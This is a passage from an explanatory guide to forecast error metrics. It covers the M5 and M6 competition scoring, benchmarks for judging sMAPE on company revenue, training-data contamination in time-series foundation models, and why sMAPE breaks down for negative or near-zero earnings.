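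Many products sell nothing on most days. A product that sells seven units on one day of the week and none on the other six has mean sales of one unit a day and median sales of zero.

| Forecast for every day | Average sMAPE | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6% | 1.00 | 7 |
| 1 | 192.9% | 1.71 | 6 |

(The sMAPE column counts a forecast of zero as perfect when sales are zero.) As with the spare part in section 3, sMAPE prefers the forecast of zero. So does the absolute error here, which means that MASE would too. Only the squared error prefers the forecast that gets the week's total right. The organisers wanted forecasts of average demand, so they replaced the absolute errors in MASE with squared ones:

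RMSSE = √(average squared error over the 28 forecast days / average squared day-to-day change in the known history)

RMSSE stands for root mean squared scaled error. The organisers then combined the scores of all the series, weighting each by its recent sales in dollars. M3 and M4 had given every series the same weight, whatever its size. In M5, a miss on a product with high dollar sales counted more than the same relative miss on one with low sales, much as a miss on a large company matters more to an investor who has most of her money in it.

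Squaring the errors means that one very bad day can outweigh many good ones within a series, as with the RMSE in section 1. The scaling and the weights do, though, stop a series from dominating merely because its numbers are large.

### M6: no single number to score

M6 moved further from sMAPE because it no longer asked for point forecasts. The organisers' page, University of Nicosia's *M6 competition*, describes a live contest from February 2022 to February 2023 on 50 S&P 500 shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. Entrants submitted forecasts and investment decisions in 12 rounds. The organisers wanted to learn whether people who forecast better also invest better.

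A percentage error would have given nearly every forecast here a terrible score regardless of skill, because a share's return over a few weeks is often close to zero and is negative almost as often as positive. Entrants instead gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in each fifth of the 100, from lowest to highest. The organisers scored these with the ranked probability score. For each fifth, it takes the forecast probability that the asset would finish in that fifth or lower, subtracts 1 if the asset did and 0 if not, and squares the difference. The score is the average of the five squares, and a lower score is better.

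An entrant with no opinion assigns a 20% probability to each fifth and scores 0.16 on average. Another entrant, who expects an asset to do well, assigns 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%, from the bottom fifth to the top. This entrant scores 0.14 if the asset finishes in the top fifth and 0.38 if it finishes in the bottom fifth. The entrant with no opinion scores 0.24 in either case. The score therefore penalizes misplaced confidence, which no measure of point forecasts can do.

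For the investment half, the organisers divided each entrant's return by how much it fluctuated. The final ranking averaged each entrant's places on forecasts and investments. Analysts' tables of company forecasts can't be scored this way because they contain no probabilities.

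## What is a good sMAPE for revenue one to three years ahead?

How fast and how evenly companies grow is a better standard for judging the sMAPE of their revenue forecasts than the thousands of scores published from the M-competitions. Theta scored 16.73% on M3's yearly series, for example, but that figure averages horizons of one to six years, and many of the series have nothing to do with companies. An analyst whose revenue forecasts score 9% therefore can't conclude that they are good just from beating Theta's score.

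### What the yearly competition data contain

The International Institute of Forecasters breaks down M3's yearly series by type, and the University of Nicosia does the same for M4:

| Type | M3 yearly series | Share | M4 yearly series | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 146 | 23% | 6,538 | 28% |
| Finance | 58 | 9% | 6,519 | 28% |
| Industry | 102 | 16% | 3,716 | 16% |
| Macro | 83 | 13% | 3,903 | 17% |
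| Demographic | 245 | 38% | 1,088 | 5% |
| Other | 11 | 2% | 1,236 | 5% |
| Total | 645 | | 23,000 | |

"Micro" is short for microeconomic, meaning single firms and households, and "macro" for macroeconomic, meaning whole economies. Neither M3's breakdown nor M4's counts company accounts separately. If these all fall under micro or finance, they make up at most 32% of M3's yearly series and 57% of M4's, and probably much less. A reader could count those in M3 by hand, because the version of the data on R-universe, a catalogue of packages for the statistics software R, includes a short description of each series.

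The length requirements also shaped the sample. According to the dataset site OpenML, half of M3's yearly series had 19 or fewer known values, not far above the minimum of 14. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) reports that the known part of M4's yearly series had between 13 and 835 values. With the six held-back years, a company needed at least 19 years of accounts to be in M4. This leaves out young companies, which are often the hardest to forecast, and companies that went bankrupt or were sold early on. A yearly series with 835 values is clearly not a company's revenue.

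### Competition scores at one, two and three years

The types differ enormously in difficulty. Njimi and Mélard, in *An Empirical Comparison between Two Automatic Procedures for Time Series*, ran two programs that choose ARIMA models automatically on M3's yearly series, after the contest had ended. Their score for each horizon seems to be an average over all horizons up to that one. Weighted by the number of series of each type, their six-year scores for one program average 18.3%, which is in line with the six-year averages for M3 in section 4. Undoing that averaging gives these approximate scores for single years:

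| Type of M3 series | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 12.3% | 20.0% | 30.3% |
| Finance | 17.2% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Industry | 9.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| Macro | 2.4% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| Demographic | 4.9% | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| Other | 16.6% | 21.8% | 27.1% |
| All yearly series | 8.3% | 12.7% | 17.3% |

The same program scored 2.4% on macro series and 17.2% on finance series one year ahead. An overall yearly score therefore depends heavily on the mix of series, and M3 includes 245 demographic series that are fairly easy to forecast. The micro row is the closest match for revenue, though it also covers other data.

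M4's official scores pool all six yearly horizons, but Castle and colleagues plotted errors one year ahead for the no-change forecast and three relatives of Theta. The scores ranged from roughly 8% to 12% on M3's yearly series and from 6.5% to 8.5% on M4's, depending on the year being forecast. They also found similar results on simulated series whose logarithm grows by 2.5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%. On those series, the no-change forecast scores 8.3% one year ahead, and it would score about 12% two years ahead and 15% three years ahead.

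M4 has a much larger share of micro and finance series than M3, which would raise its average error to 11.5% if the one-year scores in the table above held for M4's mix. Castle and colleagues plotted a figure well below that, so M4's micro and finance series must have been easier to forecast than M3's. A label like "micro" is therefore not enough to carry a score over from one dataset to another, let alone to a list of companies picked in 2026.

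### What the contests left out

An analyst reads the news, talks to managers and studies a company's own published forecast, called guidance. Castle and colleagues note that M4's organisers anonymised the variables and withheld the dates, so entrants couldn't use any subject knowledge. *Fast ES-RNN* adds that the series were linked only by broad category, so entrants couldn't compare a company with its competitors either.

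M3 and M4 contain only positive values, so they offer no guide to forecasting items that can be negative. Both also predate the pandemic and its revenue collapses and rebounds.

Analysts have more information, which should make their errors smaller, but a list of companies may include young or fast-changing ones that a contest would exclude, which could make them larger. So comparing an analyst's 9% with M3's 8.3% or 12.3% one year ahead doesn't show whether the analyst is good or bad.

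### Forecasting models that have already seen the data

Foundation models, the pretrained networks from section 4, are also harder to evaluate because developers collect their training data from the same public archives that supply the tests. The 6% figure in that section is based on research by Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. They also found that one model's training data are often another model's test data.

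*Chronos* (2024) introduced a family of models from Amazon and drew on 55 public datasets, including data from the M-competitions. Its developers trained on 28 of the datasets, holding out the last values of each series for testing. Ebrahim and colleagues report that the original Chronos trained on M4's monthly series in this way, while the real-world data that Google lists for TimesFM-3 exclude those series.

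Holding back the last values prevents a model from memorising the answers, and Smyl's winning entry in 2018 also trained on the earlier values. But the model can still learn about the test years from other series. If a recession hit hundreds of companies in the same year, and some of their series run past that year, a model could learn what comes next. Since M4's series cover different and unknown years, even the 2018 entrants who trained one model on the whole collection may have benefited from this without knowing it, as Castle and colleagues point out.

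Meyer and colleagues tested how large such an effect can be. They trained a small network on 484 series and used it to forecast the S&P 500 share index for 2020, which was not in its training data. One version had data on seven other stock indices up to the end of 2019, and the other had them up to the end of 2020, including the pandemic crash. During the crash, the second version's average error was about 12% lower. It did better in eight of ten runs. After the beginning of May, the two were equally accurate. Company revenues also move together in a crisis, so a model trained on some companies' 2020 results has an unfair advantage in forecasting other companies' revenues for that year.

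Direct overlap between training and test data can matter more. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for foundation models, compared Salesforce's original Moirai model, whose training data overlapped with the benchmark, with a new version trained without that overlap. The original usually scored better. Meyer and colleagues calculated that its MAPE was lower by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones, though the overlap was only 0.1% of the test data. The largest model gained the most. The two versions' training data also differed in other ways, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap.

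In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) reported a more reassuring result from daily rainfall records. Chronos forecast American rain gauges in its training data no better than nearby gauges that were not. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, their data were consistent with an advantage of at most about 5% of the model's error score. They then planted copies of records in the training data of six models from four families. In five of the models, a record had to appear between 8 and 80 times before the model forecast it noticeably better, and in the sixth even 320 times made no clear difference. Chronos had probably trained on each day of the original records about once.

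On this evidence, repetition matters a great deal. Meyer and colleagues found that archives often copy and rename popular datasets, so these may well recur in training data. One electricity dataset appears under three names in different collections.

None of these experiments measured the effect on M4 scores, so it is unknown how much of a model's M4 accuracy comes from familiarity. A cleaner test uses data newer than the models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested 13 methods on seven groups of series from January 2026 onwards. (One of the methods, TimesFM-3, came out in August 2026, but the Wikipedia data in its listed sources stop in 2023.) Pretrained models won five of the seven groups. Theta came first on Danish electricity data, and the methods were indistinguishable on exchange rates. The largest gain was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages,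 where the best model's error was 28% lower than that of the best classical method, but older Wikipedia data were a large part of that model's training. A model's lead on one kind of data therefore may not carry over to company accounts, which none of the seven groups contained.

### What the no-change forecast scores on a growing company

As section 2 explained, the no-change forecast's sMAPE for one year ahead is simply the company's midpoint growth rate. If a company grows at a steady rate g for h years, the score is:

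sMAPE of no-change = 200% × ((1 + g)^h − 1) / ((1 + g)^h + 1)

| Yearly growth | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 10.5% | 21.0% | 31.3% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 27.8% | 41.3% |
| 40% | 33.3% | 64.9% | 93.2% |

An sMAPE of 10% for revenue three years ahead is impressive for a company that grows 15% a year but poor for one that doesn't grow. For a company growing 5% a year, a forecast of no change in revenue has an sMAPE of about 5% one year ahead and 15% three years ahead, so a score of 10% is worse than that baseline at one year and better at three.

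Most analysts expect some growth, so their score depends on how far their expected growth is from the actual growth. If an analyst forecasts growth of 10% a year and the company grows 5%, the forecasts score 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.9% at one, two and three years ahead. Dividing each score by the number of years gives a little under 5, which is roughly the error in yearly growth in percentage points. An sMAPE of 12% three years ahead therefore corresponds to misjudging growth by about 4 points a year. This shortcut works when the errors are small and in the same direction each year.

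A group's average sMAPE depends on how many fast-growing companies it contains. Suppose that out of 100 companies, 50 don't grow, 30 grow by 5% a year, 15 by 15% and 5 by 40%. The no-change forecast then has an average sMAPE of 5.2% at one year, 10.3% at two years and 15.2% at three. The five fastest growers account for almost a third of each figure. Replacing them with five companies that don't grow would lower the three-year average to 10.6%, even though the forecasting method is the same.

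### Uneven growth and how long it lasts

Real companies don't grow evenly, and this sets a limit on how good anyone's score can be. Take a company that grows 5% in a typical year, with a log standard deviation of 0.1, so that in about two-thirds of years growth falls between −5% and 16%. Suppose also that one year's growth gives no clue about the next. The expected scores of four simple forecasts are:

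| Forecast | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.9% | 13.8% | 18.3% |
| Last year's growth rate continues | 11.2% | 19.4% | 27.1% |
| Average growth of the last five years continues | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.3% |
| Growth of 5% a year (the true typical rate) | 8.0% | 11.2% | 13.8% |

The last row shows the best anyone can do without knowing in advance which years will be good or bad. It beats a no-change forecast by less than one percentage point one year ahead and by 4.5 points three years ahead. A one-year test may therefore barely distinguish a good forecaster from one who assumes no change, unless the good forecaster knows something about the coming year. Analysts often do, because companies publish guidance and announce new contracts.

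Repeating last year's growth is the worst of the four, because it treats one unusual year as a trend. If growth were perfectly steady, it would score 0%. So the right benchmark depends on how persistent growth is. In the best-known study of this, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) found that high long-term earnings growth at American companies persisted no more than chance would produce, while sales growth was somewhat more persistent. Revenue growth therefore falls between the case in the table above and perfectly steady growth, and a forecaster should expect part of an unusual year's growth to fade.

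The M-competitions point the same way. Castle and colleagues list "dampen trends/growth rates" first among the principles that their M4 work supports, and their own simple method halves the average past trend, as Theta does. For a company that grew 40% last year, halving means forecasting 20% growth. If the company then grows 25%, 10% and 10%, the three forecasts score as follows:

| Forecast | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
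|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 22.2% | 31.6% | 40.8% |
| Growth of 40% continues | 11.3% | 35.1% | 57.9% |
| Growth of 20% a year | 4.1% | 4.6% | 13.3% |

A forecast that continues the 40% growth looks sensible after one year but is less accurate than a no-change forecast after two, so an analyst who beats the growth forecast three years ahead hasn't achieved much.

### One acquisition in an average

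Acquisitions and sales of divisions can move revenue far more than ordinary growth does. Suppose an analyst expects a company's revenue to rise from 100 to 105. On the first day of the year, the company buys a competitor with revenue of 60 and later reports total revenue of 165. The forecast has an sMAPE of 44.4%, although the analyst was exactly right about the original business. If the analyst also covers 19 other companies with an sMAPE of 3% on each, this one deal raises the average from 3% to 5.1% but leaves the median at 3%.

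Selling a business has a similar effect. If the company instead sells a division that brings in 40% of its revenue, it reports 63. The forecast of 105 then scores 50%, and the average for the 20 companies is about 5.4%.

The opposite distortion occurs when the deal is public before the analyst makes the forecast. The analyst forecasts 165 and scores 0%, while the no-change forecast of 100 scores 49.1%. If the no-change forecast scores 5% on each of the other 19 companies, its average rises to 7.2%, so this one deal adds more than two points to the analyst's lead. To avoid this, the scorer can add the competitor's past revenue to the company's, which raises the no-change forecast to 160 and lowers its score to 3.1%. Where the past figures aren't available, it is better to report companies with large deals separately.

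### A recent record for quarterly revenue

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Multi-Horizon Corporate Revenue Forecasting*, a master's thesis by Wu (2026), shows how errors in quarterly forecasts of actual company revenue grow with the horizon. Wu's sample was 155 large American companies in the S&P 500 that had been listed continuously since 1995. The forecasts came from a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that can combine a company's past revenue with other facts about it, such as its sector, recent growth, assets and equity. Wu trained it on earlier quarters and tested it on later ones.

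The MAPE was 9.31% one quarter ahead and 12.07% four quarters ahead. Another type of neural network showed a similar decline in accuracy, and the decline was largest for technology companies. In a separate test on five of the largest companies, the network's MAPE was 53.85%. Adding information from earnings call transcripts lowered it to 48.70% with a small language model trained on financial text and to 43.01% with Llama-3, a larger, general-purpose model.

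These are MAPE figures, and only some of them convert to sMAPE. A single forecast that is 9.31% off has an sMAPE of 8.9% if it is too high and 9.8% if it is too low. For 12.07%, the two values are 11.4% and 12.8%. If most of the errors were moderate, the thesis's two main results correspond to sMAPE scores of around 9% and 12%. But a few extreme errors could move the averages outside these ranges, because MAPE and sMAPE differ widely for large errors. Converting the figure for the five large companies would be guesswork, because a forecast that is 53.85% off has an sMAPE of 42.4% if it is too high and 73.7% if it is too low.

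The four-quarter result also differs from an analyst's one-year-ahead forecast because it covers a single quarter a year from now, while the analyst forecasts the total for a fiscal year. Misses in different quarters can partly cancel in the total, so the percentage error for the year can't be larger than the revenue-weighted average of the errors for its four quarters. At the start of a fiscal year, the network's error for the full year would therefore probably be below 12%.

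Wu compared the network, which had a MAPE of 12.07%, with ARIMA models and another neural network, but the simplest benchmark would be revenue in the same quarter of the previous year. That forecast would also have a MAPE of 12.07% if every company grew by 13.7%. If they all grew by 5%, its MAPE would be only 4.8%, much lower than the network's. With growth as uneven as in the example above, it would be roughly 9%. Whether the network improved on this benchmark therefore depends on how the 155 companies grew during the test quarters, which can't be determined from the MAPE alone. The task was also easier than it would be for most investors, because every company in the sample survived for three decades.

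### Reading a score

To judge an sMAPE for revenue, one needs the scores of the no-change and constant-growth forecasts for the same companies, years and horizons. Average growth over about five years is a safer choice for the constant-growth forecast than last year's growth, for the reasons given above. Scores for one, two and three years ahead belong in separate columns, because pooling them favors forecasters with a larger share of one-year forecasts.

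The benchmark should also use the information available to the forecaster. Suppose a company had revenue of 25 in each quarter of last year and has already reported 28 for each of the first two quarters of this year. If revenue for the year comes in at 112, a no-change forecast of 100 has an sMAPE of 11.3%. Adding the 56 already reported to last year's 50 for the remaining quarters gives a forecast of 106, which has an sMAPE of 5.5%. An analyst with an sMAPE of 8% beats the first benchmark but not the second.

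Finally, the median should appear beside the mean. The table shows invented one-year forecasts for five companies, including the one that made an unexpected acquisition:

| Company | Last year | Forecast | Actual | Analyst's sMAPE | No-change sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain | 200 | 204 | 206 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Water utility | 100 | 103 | 99 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Machine maker | 150 | 160 | 156 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
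| Software firm | 80 | 96 | 100 | 4.1% | 22.2% |
| Acquirer | 100 | 105 | 165 | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| Mean | | | | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| Median | | | | 4.0% | 3.9% |

The analyst's mean sMAPE of 11.2% is higher than the scores on four of the five companies, so the median of 4.0% is closer to a typical result. The analyst did better than the no-change forecast on four of the five companies, and the median of the five differences is a lead of 2 percentage points. Comparing the two medians instead suggests a tie, which is misleading because they come from different companies. The means suggest a clear lead for the analyst, but most of it comes from the software firm, whose growth the analyst anticipated.

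## What happens when the amount can be negative or close to zero?

The last table shows scores for revenue forecasts at five companies. Net income, EPS and free cash flow can be negative or close to zero, and when they are, sMAPE often doesn't measure how far off a forecast was.

### Wrong signs, zeros and pennies

If an analyst forecasts a profit and the company makes a loss, the distance between the two numbers is the size of the profit plus the size of the loss. The denominator of sMAPE is half of that same sum, so the score is 200% for any two numbers with opposite signs. These are the scores for a company that lost $1.00 per share:

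| EPS forecast | Miss | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 1.00 | 66.7% |
| −0.50 | 0.50 | 66.7% |
| −0.01 | 0.99 | 196.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 200% |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 200% |
| 100.00 | 101.00 | 200% |

When the forecast and the actual result are both negative, sMAPE works as it does when both are positive, so the forecasts of −2.00 and −0.50 get sensible scores. But when the company reports a loss, an analyst who forecast a tiny profit gets the same 200% as one who forecast earnings of $100 per share.

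A miss of two cents can also score worse than a miss of two dollars. A forecast of −$0.01 scores 200% if the company earns $0.01, while a forecast of $3.00 scores 100% if the company earns $1.00.

Hewamalage and colleagues explain that percentage errors only make sense for quantities with a zero point that makes ratios meaningful. Revenue has one, since zero revenue means no sales. Zero profit only means that costs equal revenue, and a company can pass through that point with little change in its business.

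Reported EPS is more likely than net income to be exactly zero, because companies report EPS to the cent. A company with 500 million shares and net income of $2 million earns 0.4 cents per share and reports $0.00. An EPS forecast of 0.01 then scores 200%, as does any other forecast except zero. A forecast of 0.00 is exactly right, but its score is zero divided by zero. According to *Errors on percentage errors*, Chen and Yang noted in 2004 that sMAPE is undefined in this case, so the scorer has to decide whether to count it as 0% or leave it out. The company's net income can still be scored, and a forecast of $2.2 million would score 9.5%.

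Small amounts also inflate the score when the forecast and the actual have the same sign. A three-cent miss scores 86% when the forecast is 0.05 and the actual is 0.02, but 1.5% when they are 2.05 and 2.02.

### Betting on the likelier sign

These scores affect what a forecaster should report. If an analyst thinks EPS has a 60% chance of being 1.00 and a 40% chance of being −0.50, the mean is 0.40.

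| EPS forecast | sMAPE if EPS is 1.00 | sMAPE if EPS is −0.50 | Expected sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 200% | 0% | 120% |
| 0.00 | 200% | 200% | 200% |
| 0.40 | 85.7% | 200% | 131.4% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 200% | 80% |

The best forecast is 1.00, the likelier outcome. The mean scores worse than even the less likely outcome. Hedging adds 51 points of sMAPE here, but it added less than 7 for the drug company in section 3, which would have positive revenue either way.

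A forecast of 1.00 also minimizes expected absolute error, because it is the median. Forecasting the mean instead raises the expected absolute error by 20%, from 0.60 to 0.72, but raises the expected sMAPE by 64%. The size of the possible loss doesn't affect the expected sMAPE of the 1.00 forecast. If the company stood to lose $50 per share instead of 50 cents, the mean would drop to −19.40 and the forecast's expected absolute error would rise from 0.60 to 20.40, but its expected sMAPE would still be 80%.

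sMAPE and absolute error can also favor different forecasts. Suppose EPS is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.50 to 1.50. The mean and the median are both 0.50, and the expected absolute error is lowest there. The expected sMAPE is 100% for a forecast of 0.50 but 92.8% for a forecast of 0.83. There is a 25% chance of a loss, which adds 50 points to the expected score of any positive forecast. Since the analyst can't reduce those 50 points without forecasting a loss, the best choice is the number that would be best if a profit were certain. An analyst who lowers a forecast to reflect the risk of a loss gets a worse score for it.

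### How often companies lose money

How much this matters depends on how many companies in a test make losses. Gosselin and Zhang (2026), in *The Rise of Negative Earnings and Demand Shifting Investment*, studied 19,141 US public companies outside finance and utilities. The share with negative EBITDA rose from 10.81% in 1980 to 28.04% in 2019. Over the same period, the average time that loss-making companies had been losing money rose from 1.93 to 4.08 consecutive years.

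Gu and Lev (2020), in *When A Loss Isn't Really A Loss*, found that 46% of US public companies reported an annual loss in 2019, as did 70% of high-tech and science-based companies. Losses are more common further down the income statement. In his yearly statistics on listed companies worldwide, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran found that 67% had positive EBITDA in 2024, 62% had positive operating income and 61% had positive net income. A score for EBITDA therefore includes fewer losses than a score for net income at the same companies.

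Industry matters a great deal. NYU Stern's *PE Ratio by Sector (US)* (2026), one of Damodaran's data pages, gives the share of money-losing companies in each American industry as of January 2026:

| Group | Companies | Share losing money |
|---|---|---|
| All US companies | 5,994 | 57% |
| All except financial companies | 4,822 | 64% |
| Biotechnology | 496 | 90% |
| System and application software | 309 | 70% |
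| Machinery | 105 | 43% |
| Regional banks | 568 | 14% |
| Power | 46 | 11% |
| General utilities | 14 | 0% |

The pattern is similar worldwide. In *Data Update 5 for 2026*, Damodaran (2026) found that among 48,156 companies, utilities had the smallest share losing money, and health care and technology had the largest.

Size matters at least as much, and the 57% includes many very small companies. In December 2025, 40% of the companies in the Russell 2000, an index of about 2,000 smaller American companies, had negative earnings per share over the previous 12 months, according to Apollo's *40% of Russell 2000 companies have no earnings* (2025). The Daily Upside's *The Latest Bubble Warning Sign Comes From the Russell 2000* compares that with 22% in the S&P 600, another small-company index, which requires companies to be profitable when they join. Among large American companies, losses are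 rare in most years. Forehand, who writes for the investment research firm Validea, puts the share with losses at 1.0% to 4.9% for the years from 2005 to 2019, 12.4% for 2020 and 8.5% for 2021.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a profit for a quarter of the companies that go on to make a loss, and gets the sign right for all the others. If 40% of the companies make losses, as in the Russell 2000, these sign errors add 20 points to the average sMAPE. They add only about 1 point if 1.9% make losses, as among large companies in 2018, but 6 points at the 2020 rate. Sign errors therefore affect the average much less in a sample of large companies, except in a crisis.

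When large companies make a profit, it also tends to be further from zero. FTSE Russell's *Russell 2000 Index quarterly chartbook* (2026) puts average return on assets (profit as a percentage of assets) over the five years to June 2026 at 1.92 for the Russell 2000 and 13.75 for the Russell 1000, the index of the largest American companies.

Comparisons between countries are rougher. The Australian Taxation Office's *Net losses and nil tax payable* (2019) reports that 20% to 30% of the ASX 500, a group of large companies listed in Australia, made a net loss each year from 2009 to 2018. That is a far larger share than among large American companies, though many of the ASX 500 would probably count as small in the United States. The business school IMD compared 21 economies for 2021–2022 and found that the share of companies in distress, judged by how well their profits covered their interest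 payments, ranged from 8% in Japan to 56% in Canada. Distress of this kind isn't the same as a loss, but Damodaran (2026), in *Data Update 6 for 2026*, also ranks Japan highest, and Canada and Australia lowest, for the share of companies that earn more than their investors require. An analyst who covers Japanese companies will probably have an easier time with sMAPE than an equally good analyst who covers Canadian ones.

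sMAPE breaks down for companies that move between profit and loss or stay close to zero. It works as usual for steady losses. If a biotech company loses about $2 per share every year, for example, analysts will forecast a loss too.

### Why profits land near zero

As section 2 showed, a revenue miss becomes a larger percentage miss in profit, and a thin margin makes this much worse. Suppose an analyst forecasts revenue of 1,000 and actual revenue is 980, which gives an sMAPE of 2%. The table shows the sMAPE of the profit forecast at different profit margins (profit as a share of revenue). In one column, costs match the forecast. In the other, half of the costs fall with revenue, as the cost of materials might.

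| Forecast margin | Forecast profit | sMAPE of profit, all costs fixed | sMAPE of profit, half of costs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.7% | 247 | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 22.2% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 50 | 50.0% | 23.5% |
| 3.41% | 34.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% |
| 2% | 20 | 200% | 68.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 200% | 200% |

Two of these margins come from Damodaran's 2025 figures for the world's technology companies, which have an operating margin of 24.7% when pooled together but a median margin of only 3.41%. The same 2% revenue miss would score about 8% at a company with the pooled margin and as much as 83% at one with the median margin. An average score over many technology companies mostly reflects the thin margins of the smaller ones.

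One-off charges can push profit towards zero or below it within a single quarter. Suppose an analyst forecasts EPS of 2.00 and the ordinary business earns 1.95, but the company also writes down the value of an old factory by 1.85 per share. Reported EPS is then 0.10, and the forecast has an sMAPE of 181%. Many analysts forecast adjusted earnings, which leave such charges out, and against an adjusted EPS of 1.95 the same forecast has an sMAPE of 2.5%. A scorer who takes forecasts from analysts' reports and actuals from the official accounts will mix the two definitions, and the resulting error will mostly reflect write-downs.

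Share splits cause a similar mismatch. If an analyst forecasts EPS of 3.00, the company splits its shares two for one and then reports 1.50, the forecast was exactly right but scores 66.7%. After a ten-for-one split it would score 163.6%. Restating the forecast for the new number of shares solves this, since sMAPE depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual. But if a database then rounds to the cent, it can distort the score for small amounts. After a twenty-for-one split, a forecast of 0.28 and an actual of 0.32 become 0.014 and 0.016, which round to 0.01 and 0.02, raising the score from 13.3% to 66.7%.

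Accounting rules also create losses at companies that are investing heavily. Suppose a company has revenue of 100, spends 30 on research and has other costs of 75, so it reports a loss of 5. If it could spread the research cost over three years, as it would for a machine, it would report a profit of 15. Morgan Stanley's *Good Losses, Bad Losses* (2022) notes that companies now record more of their investment as an immediate cost than ever, because more of it goes into intangible assets. The University at Buffalo's *In business, all losses are not alike* (2023) describes research that criticizes accounting standards for failing to separate losses caused by investment from losses caused by poor performance. sMAPE doesn't separate them either, because it depends only on the signs and ratio of the forecast and actual amounts.

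Managers have some influence over whether their company reports a profit or a loss. Neel (2025), in *The Upside of Loss Aversion*, studied companies in 49 countries and found a break in the distribution of net income at zero, but only in countries that rank high in loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Neel attributes the break partly to managers who avoid reporting a loss, either by improving performance or through their reporting choices. If a company on course for an EPS of −0.01 reports 0.01 instead, the sMAPE of a −0.01 forecast rises from 0% to 200%.

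Free cash flow can change sharply just because of the date of a purchase. The company in section 1 has a forecast of $220,000 for next year. If it buys an unplanned machine for $230,000 in December, free cash flow is −$10,000 and the forecast scores 200%. If it waits until January, the forecast scores 0%, but the following year's forecast of $240,000 scores 184%.

### Repairs and what they hide

Scorers who run into these problems usually change the denominator or the average, or leave out the awkward companies.

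One repair sets a floor under the denominator. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a version that Suilin introduced in 2017:

modified sMAPE = average of 200% × |forecast − actual| / max(|forecast| + |actual| + 0.1, 0.6)

When the forecast and actual are both tiny, this version divides by 0.6 instead of their sum. For a forecast of 0.05 and an actual of 0.02, the score falls from 86% to 10%. If the scorer enters the same amounts in cents, as 5 and 2, the score is 84.5%, because their sum is well above the floor of 0.6. Hewamalage and colleagues object more generally that no single floor can suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1. They also find the measure ad hoc, because it isn't clear what kind of forecast it rewards. The floor does little to correct the scores of large misses with the wrong sign. With an actual of −1, forecasts of 0.01, 1 and 100 score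 182%, 190% and 199.8%. A floor tied to each company's size, such as 1% of its revenue, would at least keep the score from changing with the units.

Capping extreme scores helps MAPE, but sMAPE is already capped at 200%. Lowering the cap to 100% halves the weight of those extreme scores in the average, but then a forecast of three times the actual value gets the same score as one with the wrong sign. The lower cap also doesn't remove the incentive to bet on one outcome. In the example above, the expected score would be 40% for a forecast of 1.00 and 91% for a forecast of the mean.

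The mean arctangent absolute percentage error, which Kim and Kim proposed in 2016, caps errors more gradually. It applies the arctangent, which levels off at about 1.57, to the ordinary percentage error. With an actual of −1, forecasts of 0.01, 1 and 100 score 0.79, 1.11 and 1.56, so worse forecasts get worse scores. But Hewamalage and colleagues point out that when the actual is zero, every nonzero forecast still gets the maximum score.

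Another option is to add up the absolute errors for several years and divide by the sum of the absolute actuals. Suppose a company's EPS was −0.50, 0.02 and 0.60 over three years, and the forecasts were −0.30, 0.05 and 0.50. The three sMAPE terms are 50%, 85.7% and 18.2%, which average 51.3%. The errors add up to 0.33 and the actuals to 1.12, so the pooled error is 29.5%, and the year with an EPS of 0.02 no longer dominates. The drawback is that a company's largest year mostly sets the scale for all the others, so early misses at a fast-growing company count for little.

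Using the median score instead of the mean leaves each term unchanged, but the result can be unaffected by the size of nearly half of them. Dropping the loss-making companies excludes them openly. The next table shows why either choice can be a serious mistake. It compares two invented forecasters who cover the same 100 companies, of which 70 make a profit and 30 make a loss.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
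|---|---|---|
| 70 profitable companies | 22% each | 20% each |
| Losses forecast as losses | 25 companies, 40% each | 10 companies, 40% each |
| Losses forecast as profits | 5 companies, 200% each | 20 companies, 200% each |
| Mean of all 100 | 35.4% | 58.0% |
| Median of all 100 | 22% | 20% |
| Mean after dropping loss-makers | 22% | 20% |

Forecaster A predicted most of the losses, which would matter a great deal to an investor. The mean rewards this, though crudely, but B does better on the median and when the loss-makers are dropped.

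Dropped cases are also atypical. *Post Loss/Profit Announcement Drift* cites earlier studies which found that analysts' errors in forecasting earnings were substantially larger for companies with losses than for those with profits. A test without loss-makers therefore makes every forecaster look better than they are, and it may leave out more than half of the listed companies in the United States. Some software similarly skips actual values of zero when computing MAPE. Hewamalage and colleagues object that this treats accuracy in those cases as unimportant, and that the score no longer corresponds to the mean, the median or any other meaningful summary of the possible outcomes.

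Dropping losses strengthens the incentive to bet. In the example with a 40% chance of a loss, a forecast of 1.00 had an expected sMAPE of 80%, all of it from the loss. If the scorer drops the company whenever it makes a loss, that forecast can only score 0%. Dropping every pair in which either number is negative would be worse, because a forecaster who is unsure about a company could remove it from the test by forecasting −0.01.

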